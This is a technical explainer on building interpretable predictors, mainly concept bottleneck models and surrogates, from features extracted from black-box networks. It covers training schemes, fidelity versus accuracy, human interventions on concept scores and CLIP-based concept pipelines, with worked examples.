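# Building interpretable predictors from features extracted from black-box models

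## What is being built and what it has to show

A neural network turns an input into a prediction using a very large number of weights, which training adjusts from examples. It can grade a scan or price a loan accurately even when nobody, including its developers, can tell from its parts why it gave a particular answer. Such a network is called a black box. One response is to extract features from the network, give them names that people understand, and fit a simple predictor to them, such as a short weighted sum or a list of rules. The aim is to keep most of the network's accuracy while making at least the last step something a person can check by hand.

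Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee by looking for signs on an X-ray, such as a narrowed space between the bones, bone spurs and calcification. An ordinary network computes the grade directly from the pixels, so a radiologist who disagrees with the grade has no scores for individual signs to check. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a network that first scores ten such signs, then computes the grade from those ten scores alone. If the network scores a smudge as a bone spur, the radiologist can set that score to zero and see what the grade becomes. Overwriting a score this way is called an intervention.

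### From input to prediction

Call the input x (here, the film). A network turns x into a representation z, a list of numbers that means nothing to a reader. A further step turns z into scores c₁ to c_k, one for each feature. A feature can be any number computed from the input; a concept is a feature that people can name and check, such as "bone spur". Last comes the prediction ŷ, which one hopes will match the true outcome y. In symbols:

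z = g(x), c = h(z), ŷ = f(c)

The steps g and h together form the concept encoder, and f is the head. In the most common design, the head is a weighted sum, ŷ = b + w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k. For example, with invented weights, severity = 0.3 + 1.2 × narrowing + 0.6 × spur. A film that scores 0.9 for narrowing and 0.8 for spur has a predicted severity of 1.86. If the spur score were zero, the prediction would fall to 1.38, and a reader can check by hand that the difference is the spur term, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

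This three-step notation follows *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs), the family that includes the knee model. The survey sorts CBMs by four modules. The input module covers the kind of data and the network that encodes it. The concept module covers where the concepts come from and what form their scores take (continuous, rounded to yes or no, or a probability distribution). The output module covers the head and its task. The training module covers whether the builder fits the encoder and head together, one after the other, or separately.

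The designs differ mostly in the concept module, especially in where c comes from. The oldest source is human annotation, in which experts label each training example for each concept. This is reliable but expensive. A cheaper source is a pretrained vision-language model, usually CLIP, which is trained to match images with text and can score an image by how closely it matches a phrase such as "striped breast". A third source is the black box itself. For instance, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the representation z as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and someone then has to work out what each entry represents. For text, a builder can also ask a language model a question, such as whether a restaurant review complains about the price, and use the answer as the score.

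Knab and colleagues distinguish concept semantics, which means choosing the concepts and defining them, from concept grounding, which means tying each concept to a pattern in the data. These sources do the two in different orders. When an annotator or a phrase supplies the name first, the detector may pick up something else. A sparse autoencoder starts with the pattern, which may then be given a name that doesn't fit.

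Some readable models need no extracted features. If the ordinary inputs already mean something to people (age, income, blood pressure), a builder can run the black box on many inputs and fit a small model to its outputs instead of the true outcomes. The small model is called a surrogate, and training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) applies this method to large language models. It generates simulated patient data around a medical hypothesis, prompts the language model across many scenarios, and fits a surrogate to the resulting input-output pairs. In the notation above, c is x, and the target is the black box's output B(x) instead of y.

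### The encoder stays opaque

In a typical CBM, as Knab and colleagues describe it, g and h are large networks and only f is simple. In the output "narrowing 0.9, spur 0.8, therefore severe", a reader can see how the scores led to the verdict, but not how the pixels produced the 0.8. The ten-sign knee model has in effect replaced one unexplained prediction with ten, which is still worthwhile if a radiologist can check the film for a spur.

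The trade-off is worse if the concept scores do not come from the signs they are named after. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) collects evidence that this happens. One group mapped the image regions that drove each concept score and found background among them. Another masked the part of the image that showed the concept, and the models still gave confident scores for it.

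Even the head is not always readable. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as the head for their second task, identifying bird species, but a small three-layer network for grading knees. A radiologist can intervene on the knee model and watch the grade change, but would struggle to work out the grade by hand.

### Accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness, completeness

Four words do most of the work in judging these systems, and papers do not always keep them apart.

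Accuracy is agreement between predictions and true outcomes. Fidelity is agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the original model's outputs, on stated inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) gives a formal version for models that output probabilities. Choose a distribution μ of inputs, and take the average squared difference between surrogate s and black box B over it:

D = E[(s(X) − B(X))²], with X drawn from μ

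A smaller D means the surrogate matches the black-box model more closely. D cannot measure accuracy because its formula omits the outcome y. It also depends on the choice of input distribution μ, since a surrogate can match closely on typical inputs and badly on rare ones. A fidelity figure is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with the inputs used to calculate it.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the prediction. Completeness depends only on the concept set, which is complete if the true concepts together contain enough information to predict the outcome. Formally, once the concepts c are known, the input x should provide no further information about the outcome y.

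Four invented patients are enough to distinguish these. In the table, the black box classifies a knee as severe whenever the X-ray has a certain clinic's tag, while the readable rule does so whenever there is a bone spur.

| Patient | Bone spur | Joint space narrowed | Clinic's tag | Truly severe | Black box | Spur rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | severe | severe |
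| B | yes | no | yes | no | severe | severe |
| C | no | no | no | yes | not severe | not severe |
| D | no | no | no | no | not severe | not severe |

The spur rule matches the black box on all four patients, so its fidelity is 100%. It matches the truth on two, so its accuracy is 50%. The rule "severe if the joint space is narrowed" would score 75% on both measures, which makes it more accurate than the black box but less faithful to it than the spur rule.

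The spur rule is also an unfaithful explanation of the black box. Cropping the tag from patient A's film changes the black box's output but not the spur rule's. Comparing outputs on these four films could not have revealed this, because the spur and the tag always occur together, so detecting it requires changing an input and observing the outputs.

Patients C and D show that the two concepts are incomplete. They have the same values for both concepts but different outcomes, so a head that uses only those concepts can get at most three of the four patients right. If a CBM with these two concepts got all four right, its concept scores would have to contain information besides spurs and narrowing, a fault known as leakage.

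A weighted sum of concept scores c is faithful in the limited sense that it produces the prediction from those scores. This doesn't guarantee anything about how the scores themselves were computed.

### Three purposes, three kinds of evidence

What a builder has to show depends on what the readable model is for.

A replacement makes the decisions itself, and the black box is no longer used. It therefore has to be accurate on cases that played no part in building it. It does not have to match the black box's predictions, since copying the black box's mistakes would make it worse. Replacement is often feasible because, on many real tasks, several models predict almost equally well while relying on different features or structures. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry,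 2026) takes it as a starting point. If one of these models is readable, it can be chosen with little loss of accuracy, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions relies on this. But the effect does not guarantee that a readable model is among the good ones for a given task, so test results have to establish that.

A surrogate explains a black box that stays in use, so it is judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the black box's. A good surrogate can have low accuracy, because it should reproduce the black box's errors. For example, an auditor who wants to know why a lender's model refuses good customers needs a surrogate that refuses them too. The usual test simply compares the two models' outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that use this test, the earliest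 from 1995.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, one of the earliest papers on such predictors, reported both accuracy and agreement with the original model. In it, Craven and Shavlik described TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree to mimic its answers. On a heart-disease data set of 303 patients, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. A standard tree grown directly from the data classified only 71.0% correctly, so TREPAN's tree could also have served as a replacement for the network.

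A surrogate can closely match a network's outputs and still predict the true values less accurately than a simple model trained directly on the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² (the share of variation a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect) was 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and an ordinary linear model trained on them scored 0.78.

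The last gap is somewhat suspicious because it is so large. If both linear models are exact least-squares fits judged on the same data, the 0.11 between them equals the part of the network's error that a linear correction could have removed. The network's total error was only 0.13, so that correction would have raised its score to about 0.98. A poorly trained network or a small test sample might explain this. The example shows that fidelity and accuracy can differ, but it is weak evidence of how much they usually do.

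Eshbaugh's housing experiment shows why the choice of inputs matters. A linear surrogate trained on the middle 80% of the income range had an R² against the network of about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 in the poorest tenth.

Even a predictor that closely matches a black-box model's outputs may reach them in a different way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one by comparing eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions. For each pair, it measured how well one model's confidence predicted the other's, and whether deleting the same sentences from the prompts affected both models similarly. The median squared correlation was 0.72 for confidence and 0.45 for the effects of deletion. Part of this gap arises because two models that both answer correctly will agree however they reach the answer, and the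 gap narrows or even reverses within groups of questions that share an answer. The stand-ins were full language models, but the same problem applies to interpretable predictors. When outputs are mostly correct, agreement on them is weak evidence that two models work the same way.

The third purpose is to learn from the black box what is worth measuring, and then to measure it without the black box. Saying that something is worth measuring makes a claim about the world, so it needs confirmation on new data. Neither the black box's accuracy nor the new predictor's fidelity to it can establish that claim.

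*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is a small example. Goodfire examined Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA data whose developers had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood. Nine sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of the detection, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments, a property that earlier work had not tied to the disease. The researchers computed fragment-length statistics directly, kept 11 of 2,478 candidates, and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to data from 81 people. On 25 people from a separate cohort, it had an AUROC of 0.78. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, and guessing would score 0.5.

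The 95% interval for the fragment-length model ran from 0.56 to 0.95. A model built on DNA methylation, the marker favoured in the literature, scored 0.55, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79. The intervals overlap so much that fragment length is only a lead worth following up, and Goodfire says the result might reflect an artefact of data collection rather than the disease.

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extracted 4,285 features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and tested each against 141 diseases that appeared one to four years later. Chance alone would produce thousands of associations across 604,185 tests at the usual 5% threshold, so the threshold was divided by the number of tests. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features. Of these associations, 69% replicated in held-out patients at the original site, 74% at a second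 site, and 55% at a third site, which was out of state and lacked the laboratory features. The threshold for replication was looser than the one for discovery, as is normal. Replication at other sites shows that a feature predicts disease at more than one hospital, but not that it is related to the cause.

### A short history

The idea is older than its current vocabulary. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* described extracting rules from trained networks, and experts could follow these rules. By 1995 there were enough such methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to survey. *Understanding the data* summarises the criteria for their quality as accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Craven and Shavlik also had the third purpose in mind. They argued that a readable copy of a network could reveal relationships in the data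 that nobody had noticed.

The use of named concepts came from computer vision. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with various animals, and put a layer of attributes between image and label. The system could recognise an animal without any training pictures of it. Networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon became more accurate, and attribute-based systems remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce.

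Koh and colleagues revived it in 2020 by showing that almost any modern network could be trained with a concept layer if labelled concepts were available. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two CBM papers from that year, 11 from 2023 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers use only images, and linear heads are by far the most common type.

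## Training a predictor on concepts labelled by people

When people label the concepts, each training example must include the input x, the true outcome y, and a list of concept labels c, such as "bone spur: yes". After training, new cases need no concept labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a task with m concepts multiplies the annotation cost by m, so few suitable datasets exist.

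To turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues only had to resize one layer to have one unit per concept and train the network on two losses instead of one. A loss is a number that grows with the size of the mistakes, and training adjusts the weights to shrink it. The concept loss, ℓ_C, compares each concept score with its label, and the outcome loss, ℓ_Y, compares the final prediction with the true outcome.

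### Three ways to fit the encoder and the head

We write e(x) for the scores that the whole encoder produces and f for the head. The index i runs over training examples and j over concepts.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, and the head learns from the true labels:

e minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ_C(eⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and f minimises Σᵢ ℓ_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

The head's weights then describe how the real concepts relate to the outcome. In use, however, the head receives e(x), which contains errors that were absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls this a train-test mismatch.

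Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, then freezes it and fits the head to its scores:

f minimises Σᵢ ℓ_Y(f(e(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

This removes the mismatch, because the head can learn to give less weight to a concept that the encoder scores inaccurately. The encoder is still not trained on the outcome loss.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

e and f minimise Σᵢ [ℓ_Y(f(e(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ ℓ_C(eⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

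λ sets how much weight the concept labels have in training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with an unlabelled narrow layer. As λ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training. At values in between, the encoder can adjust the concept scores to make the final prediction more accurate, but this makes each score a less reliable measure of the concept it is named after. The effect of a given λ also depends on the number of concepts, because the concept loss is a sum over them. With λ at 0.01, 112 concepts have a combined weight of about 1.1, while ten concepts have a combined weight of only 0.1.

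### The knee and bird experiments

For the knee task, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with different people in the training and test sets. The severity grade ran from 0 to 3. The ten concepts covered bone spurs, hardened bone and joint-space narrowing at different places in the knee. The second task used CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

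| Training | Knee grade error (RMSE) | Knee concept error (RMSE) | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

RMSE, the root mean squared error, measures the typical size of a mistake. Knee concepts and knee grades are on different scales, so figures are comparable only within a column. On knees, the concept layer did not increase error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On birds, the concept layer lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two schemes. Independent training showed little of the predicted penalty. On birds it did as well as sequential training,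 and on knees its result varied so much between runs (±0.024) that the gap between the two may be due to chance.

The standard network does not output concept scores, so the researchers trained linear probes (linear classifiers fitted to its internal representation) to recover them. The probes did clearly worse than the bottleneck models. If a builder knows in advance which concepts matter, training the model on them works better than trying to recover them after training.

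A 3.4% error in predicting 112 bird concepts means about four wrong scores per photograph. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that a single wrong concept was enough to raise the species error by 25%.

Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one kind of place in training and shuffling the matches for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the bottleneck models did so in between 48% and 50%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds and any one background is less useful to the encoder for predicting it. The researchers designed the test so that relying on backgrounds would cause errors, and they do not expect every concept set to protect against this.

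Both sets of labels have a flaw that affects what follows. In CUB, a single crowd worker who was not a bird expert labelled each photograph, and workers disagreed about things like whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", every crow got that label. The resulting labels describe the species instead of the photograph, so they are wrong for a young bird or a female that looks different.

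Radiologists labelled each knee X-ray individually. But the Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded signs other than joint-space narrowing only for people who had reached a threshold grade in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A zero for bone spurs can therefore mean either that the knee had none or that nobody checked, and whether anybody checked depends on the grade that the model is supposed to predict.

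### Correcting a score by hand

Suppose a head decides whether a bird belongs to a certain species from three concepts, with invented weights:

logit = −1 + 2(striped) + 1.5(crest) − 2(plain sides)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). If the encoder scores the concepts 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the logit is −1 + 0.2 + 1.35 − 0.4 = 0.15 and the probability is about 0.54. If a birdwatcher sees stripes and changes only the "striped" score, from 0.1 to 1, the logit rises to 1.95 and the probability to about 0.88.

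Many heads take each concept's logit as input instead of its probability, and no finite logit means "certainly present". When correcting a concept, Koh and colleagues set its logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also trained a joint bird model that passed probabilities to the head. Before any correction, its error was higher than that of the version using logits (22.4% against 19.9%), but corrections reduced its error more.

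In these tests, a program stood in for the radiologist or birdwatcher, replacing predicted concept scores with the dataset's labels and recomputing the prediction. On the knee task, replacing two concepts cut the grade error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, because its head was trained on the labels. A joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true values. Builders who expect people to correct scores therefore have good reason to prefer independent training, and those who use joint training should test corrections before choosing λ.

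On the knee X-ray task, correcting the predicted concepts helped less when the head was a single linear layer than when it was a small network, although the two were about equally accurate before correction. This is a drawback for interpretable models, because the linear head is easier to read. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Corrections also helped a lot on birds, but that result is weaker evidence because the "true" values came from the majority vote, so each correction gave the model a fact about the species it had to predict. When Shin and colleagues replaced every predicted concept on CUB with its true value, the error fell to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs that experts had annotated, the error stayed around 29%, and corrections made predictions worse under sequential and joint training.

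### Choosing which score to check

Nobody will check 112 scores per photograph, so the order matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for ranking concepts, and four of them are easy to apply to the bird above. The uncertainty rule picks the score closest to 0.5. The contribution rule picks the concept that adds or subtracts most in the current prediction. The expected-change rule works out how far the prediction would move if the concept turned out absent or present, and weights the two cases by the current score c:

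(1 − c) × D(prediction if absent, current prediction) + c × D(prediction if present, current prediction)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The largest-error rule compares each score with the true value, so it can be used only as a benchmark. The bird in the table really has stripes and a crest, and its sides are not plain.

| Rule | Striped (0.1) | Crest (0.9) | Plain sides (0.2) | Checked first |
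|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, 1/\|c − 0.5\| | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | plain sides |
| Contribution, \|c × weight\| | 0.2 | 1.35 | 0.4 | crest |
| Expected change | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.067 | plain sides |
| Largest error (needs the truth) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | striped |

None of the usable rules starts with the incorrect score. They all rely on the encoder's own scores, which makes a confident mistake hard to detect.

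Rules for choosing which concepts to correct first still help on average. Halving the species error on CUB took 43 corrections in random order and 12 in order of uncertainty. The advantage is smaller when one check settles a whole group of attributes, as a look at the wing settles every wing colour. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. Checking by group is closer to how a person would work. On SkinCon, the expected-change rule did best, but by a smaller margin.

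Some researchers set a concept to zero when the relevant part is out of view. This can make a correct score wrong, since a black tern still has black wings when they are hidden. When Shin and colleagues tried it on photographs where every concept score was already right, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. The main text of Koh and colleagues' paper describes leaving the concepts for hidden parts unchanged, but the appendix describes setting them to zero, so anyone reusing the method will need to check which version the code follows.

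*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) was another early study of which concepts to ask a person about. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) describes later work that learns from data the order in which to ask about concepts, and a method that stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar cases. Skirzyński and colleagues rank concepts by how strongly the prediction responds to them. They also measure the benefit of correction as accuracy after correction minus the accuracy of a black box. This is a better test than improvement over the uncorrected model, although the black box gets no human help.

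### When the annotator is wrong

Simulated corrections assume a person who always knows the answer. The assumption enters twice, because the training labels come from people too.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random before training. On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. Flipping 40% lowered it from 74.3% to 4.0%, even though accuracy on the concepts themselves fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%. With 112 concepts, that is a rise from about four wrong scores per photograph to about sixteen. When every concept was corrected to its true value after training, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% species accuracy, but the one trained with 40% noise reached only 53.1%. At 30% noise, accuracy fell by 51 points on CUB but by only 9.4 on a second animal dataset. Real annotators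 also make systematic mistakes, such as confusing red with reddish-brown, so these figures are only a rough guide to any particular dataset.

The same researchers entered wrong corrections on purpose. The model trained on clean labels tolerated a few of them, but the models trained on noisy labels lost accuracy quickly.

One remedy is for the system to learn when to ask a person. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept classifier an extra output that means "defer". If that output scores highest, the system uses the person's label. Training rewards deferral on examples where the person was right, but also penalises each deferral so that the system does not defer everything. A second classifier can defer the final decision in the same way. On one photograph of a sparrow half hidden by grass, the system deferred five of the 112 concepts.

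Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible annotators on CUB by drawing labels at random according to how unsure the original annotators had said they were. A system that could defer concepts to these simulated annotators identified species no better than one that could not. The method also needs the expert's answers on the training examples, and it models only one expert.

### Variants and what they repair

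The basic design gives each concept one number and treats the concepts as independent given the image. Using one number per concept hurts accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. Unlabelled units can be added beside the concepts to recover accuracy, but Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found in *Concept Embedding Models* that correcting the concept values then had little effect, because the head could use the unlabelled units instead.

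They proposed concept embeddings instead. For each concept the network computes two vectors (lists of numbers), v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p. The head receives the mixture

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

With p at 0.1, the mixture is mostly v⁻. If a person sees that the concept is present, they can set p to 1, and the head then receives only v⁺. During training, the method replaces each p with the true label a quarter of the time, so the head learns to respond to corrections. On face photographs with only six labelled concepts, the model was about 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

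Representing each concept as a vector makes the model harder to interpret. In one experiment with 28 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, a user would see 28 probabilities while the prediction head received 448 numbers. The vectors for a single concept, white wings, also grouped birds by species, so they carried far more information than whether a bird had white wings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the model withstood a few wrong corrections, and suggest that the "incorrect" vector still held information about the answer. If so, the model is robust because of concept leakage, where the vectors carry information beyond their labels.

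With hard concepts, the head receives only whether each concept is present or absent. This blocks the extra information that soft scores can carry, but usually lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues (2022) combined hard concepts with an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each from the image and the concepts before it. A black crown can then raise the probability of a black throat. Park (2026) notes two drawbacks in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*. The encoder must predict the concepts one at a time, and correcting a concept directly updates only those later in the order. Updating the earlier ones takes repeated sampling.

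The stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues has no such order. Its encoder predicts a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits, with a mean μ for each concept and a covariance Σ for each pair. When a person corrects concept a and the method moves its logit to η, the mean for concept b becomes

μ_b + (Σ_ab / Σ_aa)(η − μ_a)

For example, suppose the logits for "yellow body" and "yellow crown" both start at −1, a probability of about 0.27, with variance 1 and covariance 0.8. If a correction moves the body's logit to 2, the crown's rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to 1.4, a probability of about 0.80. The percentile rule can fail here because, if the encoder's logit was already above the 95th percentile, confirming the concept would lower that logit and those of related concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose the new logit so that it always moves in the right direction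 and stays within a plausible range.

Park's own model replaces the normal distribution with a set of typical concept profiles, and when someone corrects a concept, it reweights the profiles by Bayes' rule. Suppose people in photographs are equally likely to be dressed up or casual. Someone dressed up wears earrings and a necklace independently, each with probability 0.8, and for someone casual each probability is 0.2. Confirming earrings raises the probability of "dressed up" from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of a necklace from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This update is exact, whereas the stochastic model has to search for a suitable logit each time.

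*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another method, in which a network learns to revise all the concepts after one correction. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds unlabelled variables for information the concepts miss and lets corrections update those too. All these methods extend a correction's effect beyond the corrected concept, and would do so just as much if the correction were wrong.

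### Choosing the concepts and testing whether they suffice

Some fields already have an agreed list of concepts, as radiology does for knees. Where none exists, an algorithm can propose candidates for an expert to judge. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) generate many concept sets that predict well, keep a few that differ from each other, and let the expert choose. The expert can also keep one concept and request others to complete the set. On hospital records with five planted concepts, such as heart rate beyond a danger threshold, the method found four and missed the one for blood pressure.

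Knab and colleagues describe a good set of concepts as large enough to predict the outcome and small enough to inspect. Rare concepts are hard to learn. Koh and colleagues began with 18 knee signs and dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training data, because including them made the predicted grades less accurate. They also cut the bird attributes from 312 to 112 by keeping those present in at least ten species. Dropping a rare sign may improve average accuracy but still harm the few patients who have it.

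Koh and colleagues' analysis of a simple linear case gives a rough idea of when a short list pays off. Let d be the number of inputs, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the noise in the concepts and the outcome. With plenty of data, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a direct model, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

If there are a tenth as many concepts as inputs, and the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the outcome, the ratio is at most 0.18. The ratio approaches 1 as the concepts get noisier. The formula assumes that the concepts are complete.

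A longer list of concepts also gives detector errors more chances to change the prediction. In one of Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmarks, the task is to check Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 hold. If each detector independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, the system rejects about 24% of valid boards (1 − 0.99²⁷).

A builder can test whether the concepts are complete by training a head on the true concept labels and measuring its error on held-out cases, again using true labels. This test doesn't use the encoder, so any error comes from the concepts, the labels or the head. It helps to try a flexible head as well as a linear one, because a linear head can fail even when the concepts are complete. For example, no linear head can compute the outcome "exactly one of two concepts is present". If a flexible head with true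 labels still does clearly worse than a black box, the likely cause is a missing concept or noisy labels. Shin and colleagues hid half the relevant concepts in artificial data, and about 13% of predictions stayed wrong even after they had corrected all the remaining concepts.

The test means little on CUB as researchers usually prepare it. After the majority vote, every bird of a species has the same 112 labels, so a head can predict the species perfectly as long as no two species have identical labels. Testing on the original labels for each photograph would be more informative, but they are so noisy that a poor result would not prove a concept was missing. Of the 123 papers on concept bottleneck models that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed, 72 used CUB.

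## Getting image concepts from pretrained models instead of annotators

Without human concept labels, a builder can get concept scores from a pretrained image-text model. Adding a concept then takes almost no work, so the predictor can use thousands instead of a hundred. But human labels were also the main evidence that a score measures the concept it is named after, and high accuracy is a poor substitute.

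### How CLIP scores a phrase

CLIP, the usual choice, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length (512 in one common version). OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and its caption get similar lists. To score a phrase against an image, a builder scales both lists to length 1 and takes their dot product. With z for the image's list and t for the phrase's, the score is

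c = t · z = t₁z₁ + t₂z₂ + … + t_d z_d

Suppose the lists had only three entries and an image had z = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The phrase "striped breast", with t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. "Steering wheel", with t = (0, 0.6, 0.8), would score 0.36.

Any string of letters gets a score this way, even a meaningless one. The score is also for the whole image and doesn't show where in it the phrase applies. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives the example of a belted kingfisher for which "orange streaks" scored highly although the bird had none.

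### The pipelines of 2022 to 2024

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou proposed the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM) in 2022. It uses a trained network without changing it. For each concept, the builder collects images that show it and images that don't, then fits a linear classifier to separate their representations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction, and a new image's score is how far its representation lies along that direction. If the network is CLIP's image encoder, the text embedding t of the concept's phrase can serve as the direction, so no example images are needed. A sparse linear head then predicts the class from the scores.

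The head alone lost a lot of accuracy on some tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a post-hoc CBM using CLIP scored 56.0%, while a linear probe on the same representation scored 70.1%. The optional remedy is a residual, a second predictor r that works directly from the representation:

ŷ = f(c) + r(z)

With the residual, accuracy rose to 69.9%. But the concept weights describe only f(c), and much of the prediction may come from r(z).

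Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the need for example images and allowed any network as the backbone, the part that computes z. They prompted GPT-3, a language model, for each class's most important features, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases that were long, that nearly copied a class name or another phrase, or that CLIP hardly detected in the training images. These filters make the model more readable, since without them the three largest weights for the class "automobile" in one model belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car".

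Next comes a concept layer, c = Wz, which Oikarinen and colleagues trained to imitate CLIP. For one phrase, let q be the layer's scores on all the training images and P be CLIP's scores on the same images. They standardised both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubed every entry, and measured the cosine between the results:

sim(q, P) = (q³ · P³) / (‖q³‖ ‖P³‖)

Cubing gives the clearest examples most of the influence, since an image three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27 and an image one standard deviation above counts as 1. Training chooses W to make the similarity high for all phrases, and the method drops any phrase whose similarity stays below 0.45 on validation images. CLIP is not needed after this stage.

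The last step fits a linear head with a penalty on the size of its weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the penalty to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the resulting model used 4,505 concepts and reached 71.95% accuracy. The original network reached 76.13%, or 74.35% with an equally sparse head on its unnamed features. Because the concept model's head was readable, they could also correct it by hand. Changing ten weights fixed 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong.

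LaBo, the method that Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, introduced, trains no concept layer and uses CLIP's dot products as the scores. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, which a second language model splits into short phrases. A greedy search then picks 50 phrases per class to maximise

F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(c′, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases, and D(c) is high when a phrase matches only a few classes. The second sum adds up the similarity φ between each candidate c′ and its nearest chosen phrase, so it rewards a varied selection. The head starts training with extra weight between each class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote about it.

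This head start helps when images are scarce. Across 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 63.35% accuracy with one training image per class, against 51.69% for a linear probe. With all the training images, it averaged 85.72%, slightly below the probe's 87.38%. The choice of phrases hardly mattered with that much data, since picking them at random from each class's candidates lowered accuracy by less than a point.

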